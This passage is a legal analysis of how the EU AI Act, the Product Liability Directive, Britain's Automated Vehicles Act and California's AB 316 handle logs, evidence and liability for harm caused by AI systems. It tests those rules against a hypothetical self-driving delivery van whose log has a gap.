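Articles 19 and 26 require developers and deployers to keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other laws provide otherwise. The Product Liability Directive gives people three years to sue, counted from when they knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and the company responsible. Someone injured in March 2029 might therefore sue in February 2032, but a company that kept its logs for only six months could have deleted them in September 2029.

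Article 73 requires developers to report serious incidents, which include deaths and serious harm to health, to the authorities in the country where they happened. Developers usually have 15 days after learning of an incident to report it, but only 10 days for a death and two for a widespread incident or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI*, by the law firm Abreu Advogados, notes that developers supervised exclusively by the EU's AI Office now report to that office instead.

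The developer must then investigate. Until it has informed the authorities, it must not change the system in a way that could affect a later inquiry into the causes. This rule guards against a company destroying evidence while repairing the damage, as OpenAI risked doing when it rebuilt its compromised service. However, the high-risk rules would not have covered OpenAI's unreleased research model, because the Act generally exempts testing before release.

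Companies that break these duties face fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for smaller firms. The Act does not give injured people a right to compensation.

### Why the main duties start late

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the AI Act's high-risk rules from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for the products in Annex I. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). It did not postpone Article 73, but that article has little effect until the rules that define high-risk systems apply.

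The amendment's preamble attributes the delay to late technical standards, national authorities that were not ready, and a heavier burden on companies than lawmakers had expected. The complaint about standards is reasonable, because Article 12 alone does not specify how detailed a log must be.

The transitional rule is harder to defend. A company that has lawfully put at least one unit of a system on the market before the relevant date can keep selling the same model without meeting the high-risk requirements, as long as it does not significantly change the design. Developers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must still comply by 2 August 2030. Other developers have a reason to release products before the deadline and then avoid redesigning them, even if a redesign would make them safer.

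### The Product Liability Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) replaces a product liability law from 1985. Member countries have until 9 December 2026 to write it into their own laws. It applies to products placed on the market or first used commercially after 8 December 2026. A correction in May 2026 changed this from "after 9 December", which would have left products released on 9 December covered by neither law.

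The directive explicitly treats software as a product, except free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. A manufacturer is liable for a defective product even if it was not careless, but the claimant must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property or data. Uber's drivers could not have used it to claim for a lost livelihood alone.

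Claimants often cannot prove a defect without the manufacturer's records. Chambers' *Defective by Design*, a legal commentary, says that manufacturers usually know far more about a product than the people it injures, and calls the stronger right to disclosure the directive's most significant innovation. Under Article 9, a claimant who presents enough facts to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence at its disposal. The court can also require the defendant to present that evidence in an understandable form, which would help when only the developer's engineers can read the original file.

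Article 10 then allows courts to presume some of what the claimant would otherwise have to prove.

| If the claimant establishes that | The court presumes |
|---|---|
| the defendant did not disclose relevant evidence as required | a defect |
| the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm | a defect |
| an obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the harm | a defect |
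| the product was defective and the harm is typical of that defect | that the defect caused the harm |
| proof is excessively difficult, for example because the technology is complex, and a defect or causal link is likely | the defect, the causal link or both |

While lawmakers were negotiating the directive, business groups objected that these presumptions come close to reversing the burden of proof and that disclosure could expose trade secrets. The first objection overstates what changed. To trigger the last presumption, the claimant must show that a defect or causal link is likely, not just that the product is complicated, and the defendant can rebut any of the presumptions. Courts must limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, and they can keep sensitive material confidential.

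A European court can presume a defect without finding that the company intended to hide evidence, whereas an American federal court must find such intent before drawing an adverse inference. But the claimant may still have to convince the European court that the evidence exists. Tesla denied having the crash snapshot, and a European court that believed such a denial would have had no reason to presume a defect.

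### Developers are easier to sue than deployers

Article 8 makes manufacturers liable, including makers of defective components such as software. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the claimant can also sue the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative, and sometimes the company that stored and shipped the product. Distributors and online marketplaces are liable in limited circumstances. Article 8 does not list companies that only use the product.

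A deployer becomes liable as a manufacturer if it substantially modifies a product without the original manufacturer's approval and then sells it or puts it into service. A company that develops a product for its own use also counts as a manufacturer. Uber's self-driving division would have qualified on that basis, but a hospital or employer that buys finished software generally would not.

The directive also prevents a manufacturer from reducing its liability because someone else contributed to the accident. Under this rule, a court could have held Tesla liable for all the compensatory damages in the Key Largo case instead of 33%, although Tesla might then have been able to recover part of them from the driver. A court may still reduce the award if the injured person was at fault.

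A manufacturer can defend itself by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. For software under the manufacturer's control, that includes knowledge gained after release. Because of this defence, Matthias's responsibility gap can still arise in some cases. Member countries may remove the defence for particular kinds of product if they can justify this in the public interest.

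### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in September 2022, would have made deployers easier to sue. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

The proposal concerned fault-based claims under national law, which can be brought against deployers as well as developers and can cover harms such as discrimination. A court could have ordered either to disclose or preserve evidence about a high-risk system, in some cases before the victim sued. If the company disobeyed, the court would have presumed that it had broken the relevant duty of care. If the claimant established fault and the other conditions were met, the court could also have presumed that the fault led to the AI's harmful output.

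Business groups thought the new product liability rules made the proposal unnecessary, and consumer advocates complained that it still required victims to prove fault. But its withdrawal leaves a gap in the EU's rules. The AI Act requires deployers to assign competent overseers and keep logs, but someone harmed by a deployer's failure to do so must rely on national rules of evidence, which vary.

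### Britain's authorised companies and licensed operators

Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* applies to vehicles that can drive safely and legally without a person having to watch the road and be ready to intervene. It therefore would not cover Tesla's Autopilot or a test car with a safety driver, such as the one in Tempe.

Before anyone can use such a vehicle as self-driving, the government must authorise it and designate an "authorised self-driving entity", which will usually be the developer. The entity is responsible for ensuring that the vehicle continues to drive safely and legally. It must have a good reputation and sound finances, and its name goes on a public register.

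Some vehicles will have a "user-in-charge", a person who sits in a position to drive but does not have to watch the road while the system is on. That person is immune from prosecution for how the vehicle drives itself, unless the car issues a proper request to take over and the person does not do so within the allotted time. That time must be long enough for the person to prepare, and the car must handle a lack of response safely. These conditions would rule out a last-second handover like the one in Key Largo.

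Anyone who claims the immunity must prove that they were the user-in-charge at the time, and therefore that the system was on. An accused person may need the log as much as an injured person does, and the company will normally hold it.

If nobody in the vehicle is ready to drive, a licensed company must oversee the journey and deal with any problems. The Act calls this company an "operator", but it has the role of a deployer. The Department for Transport's *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework* (2025) notes that one organisation might be both the authorised company and the licensed one.

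Under the Act, a company commits an offence if it gives the government false or misleading safety information, or fails to provide information it must, unless it took all reasonable precautions. Regulations can require the company to nominate an individual who is responsible for that information, much as British financial rules assign duties to named managers. If the company commits the offence, that individual does too, unless they took all reasonable precautions, and can go to prison for up to five years. Anyone who deliberately destroys such information faces the same maximum sentence.

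The maximum sentence rises to 14 years if accurate information would have revealed a heightened risk of a particular kind of dangerous incident, and an incident of that kind then kills or seriously injures someone. Cruise paid a criminal fine after its reports left out that its car had dragged someone. If a British company did the same, its nominated individual could go to prison, and could face the longer sentence if another of the company's cars later killed or seriously injured someone by dragging them.

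### What the British Act leaves to regulations

The Act is much less definite about logs. It allows regulations to require companies to collect and share information, but sets no minimum content or retention period. The government is considering a requirement to keep key data for up to 39 months, according to Slaughter and May's *Shaping the future of automated vehicles*. That would be three months longer than the usual time limit for injury claims in England, and far longer than the AI Act's minimum.

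Mondaq's *Consultation On The Wider Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains that insurers want access to the data because they need to know whether a person or the software was in control. Clinch and Chamberlayne, in *Stewarts Responds To Department For Transport*, criticise the government's draft safety principles for not expressly addressing data collection or monitoring. The industry group techUK supports the draft's safety standard of a careful and competent human driver, but wants the government to apply the principles flexibly (*Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government*).

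Parliament has to approve those principles before the government can authorise any vehicle. The official online text, *Automated Vehicles Act 2024, Part 1*, still marks the rules on authorised and licensed companies as "prospective", meaning not yet in force. The law firm CMS expects full implementation in the second half of 2027 (*UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*).

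Uber and the British company Wayve have offered rides in self-driving taxis in London since 3 September 2026, with a safety driver at the wheel. The Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 makes insurers pay for injuries caused by a vehicle that was driving itself, without the victim having to prove negligence. Anthony Gold Solicitors' *Who Is Liable When A Robotaxi Crashes In Britain?* (2026) argues that this rule probably does not apply when a safety driver has to monitor the vehicle. A passenger or pedestrian hurt by one of these taxis might therefore have to prove who was at fault.

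### The defence that AB 316 removes

California's AB 316 has applied since 1 January 2026. In civil cases, it bars defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from arguing as a defence that the AI autonomously caused the harm (FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*).

The Senate Rules Committee's *AB 316* (2025), an analysis prepared for California's senators, found no case in which this defence had succeeded. Its example of a failed attempt is a Canadian case in which Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a passenger that he could apply for a bereavement discount after his trip. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, but a tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay C$812.02. The bill's supporters wanted to settle the point without years of litigation in California's courts.

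The trade group TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce accepted the aim but feared that courts would read the bill as barring all evidence about how an AI system behaved. A company might need that evidence to show that something else caused the accident or that another party was partly to blame. In September 2025 legislators amended the bill to address this concern. Defendants can still dispute causation, argue that they could not have foreseen the harm, and present evidence that someone else shared the fault.

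This compromise is fair, but it leaves AB 316 with a narrow effect. A company can no longer argue that it is not responsible because the AI made its own decision, but it can still argue that it was not careless because nobody could have predicted what the AI would do. That argument is close to Matthias's, and a court has to judge it on the evidence. AB 316 does not create a new right to compensation, require anyone to keep a log, or change who has to prove what.

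### The missing minute under each law

The table applies the four laws to the delivery van, assuming that the accident happens once all of them are in force and that the developer released the van after 8 December 2026.

| | AI Act | Product Liability Directive | Automated Vehicles Act | AB 316 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Does it cover the van?** | Mostly not | Yes, in the EU | Yes, in Britain | Yes, in California |
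| **Who must produce evidence?** | Nobody, for this van | The developer, if the court orders it | Both companies, if regulations or an official notice require it | Nobody; other rules apply |
| **What may a court presume?** | Nothing | A defect, a causal link or both | Nothing about fault | Nothing |
| **Who pays the pedestrian?** | Nobody, under this law | The developer | The van's insurer, under the 2018 Act | Any company she proves liable |

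The AI Act largely leaves road vehicles to the EU's vehicle-approval laws, which require automated vehicles to carry event data recorders. A small delivery robot on the pavement might count as machinery instead. The EU has also moved machinery out of the AI Act's main high-risk rules, but the Commission must add matching requirements to the machinery law by August 2028, including ones for keeping logs and reporting incidents.

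Under the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), what the pedestrian must prove depends on why the log has a gap. If the developer has the data and does not disclose it when ordered, the court presumes that the van was defective. According to the directive's preamble, the court should also presume a defect if the van lacked a recorder that the law required. If the developer lawfully deleted the data before it had any reason to expect a claim, it has nothing to disclose. The pedestrian would then need other evidence that a defect was likely, such as traffic-camera footage or reports of similar accidents, and would have to persuade the court that full proof was excessively difficult.

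Her position is worse if only the parcel company has the log. That company is not a manufacturer, so she cannot sue it under the directive or use Article 9 to get its records. She would have to rely on national law, which might not help her. The AI Liability Directive might not have filled this gap, because its disclosure rule covered only systems that the AI Act classes as high-risk.

Suppose the missing data would have shown that mud covered one of the van's sensors. Mondaq's *How Will The Transport Manager’s Role Change When Fleets Become Automated?* gives a similar example, in which investigators would ask why the vehicle left the depot in that condition. The parcel company may have been negligent, but the developer could also be liable if a safe van would not have driven with a blocked sensor. In the EU, the pedestrian would probably claim first from the van's compulsory motor insurance.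 An insurer that pays her can take over her claim against the developer and use the directive's rules on evidence.

In Britain, the government could demand records from both companies and require their staff to answer questions. Inspectors who investigate accidents without assigning blame could order people to hand over evidence or leave it undisturbed. But the Act gives the pedestrian no right to see what officials collect, and officials who disclose it without legal authority commit an offence. She would have to get the log from the insurer or through a court.

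She may not need the log to get paid, since the insurer must compensate her if the van was driving itself. The missing minute could still cause a dispute if the employee in the control room might have been steering remotely. She would then have to show that the software was in control or prove that the employee was negligent. The government could also order either company to compensate her if it broke a regulatory requirement and she was hurt as a result.

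In California, neither company could blame the van's software for acting on its own, but the pedestrian would still have to prove negligence or a defect. Her best evidence would be the sensor data that a separate law, California's Vehicle Code, requires an autonomous vehicle to store from at least 30 seconds before a collision. The data must be stored in a form that nobody can overwrite and kept for three years. If a company deliberately suppressed the recording, the jury could hold that against the company. If the recorder failed, she could argue that the failure breached the Vehicle Code, but she would still have to prove what caused the collision.
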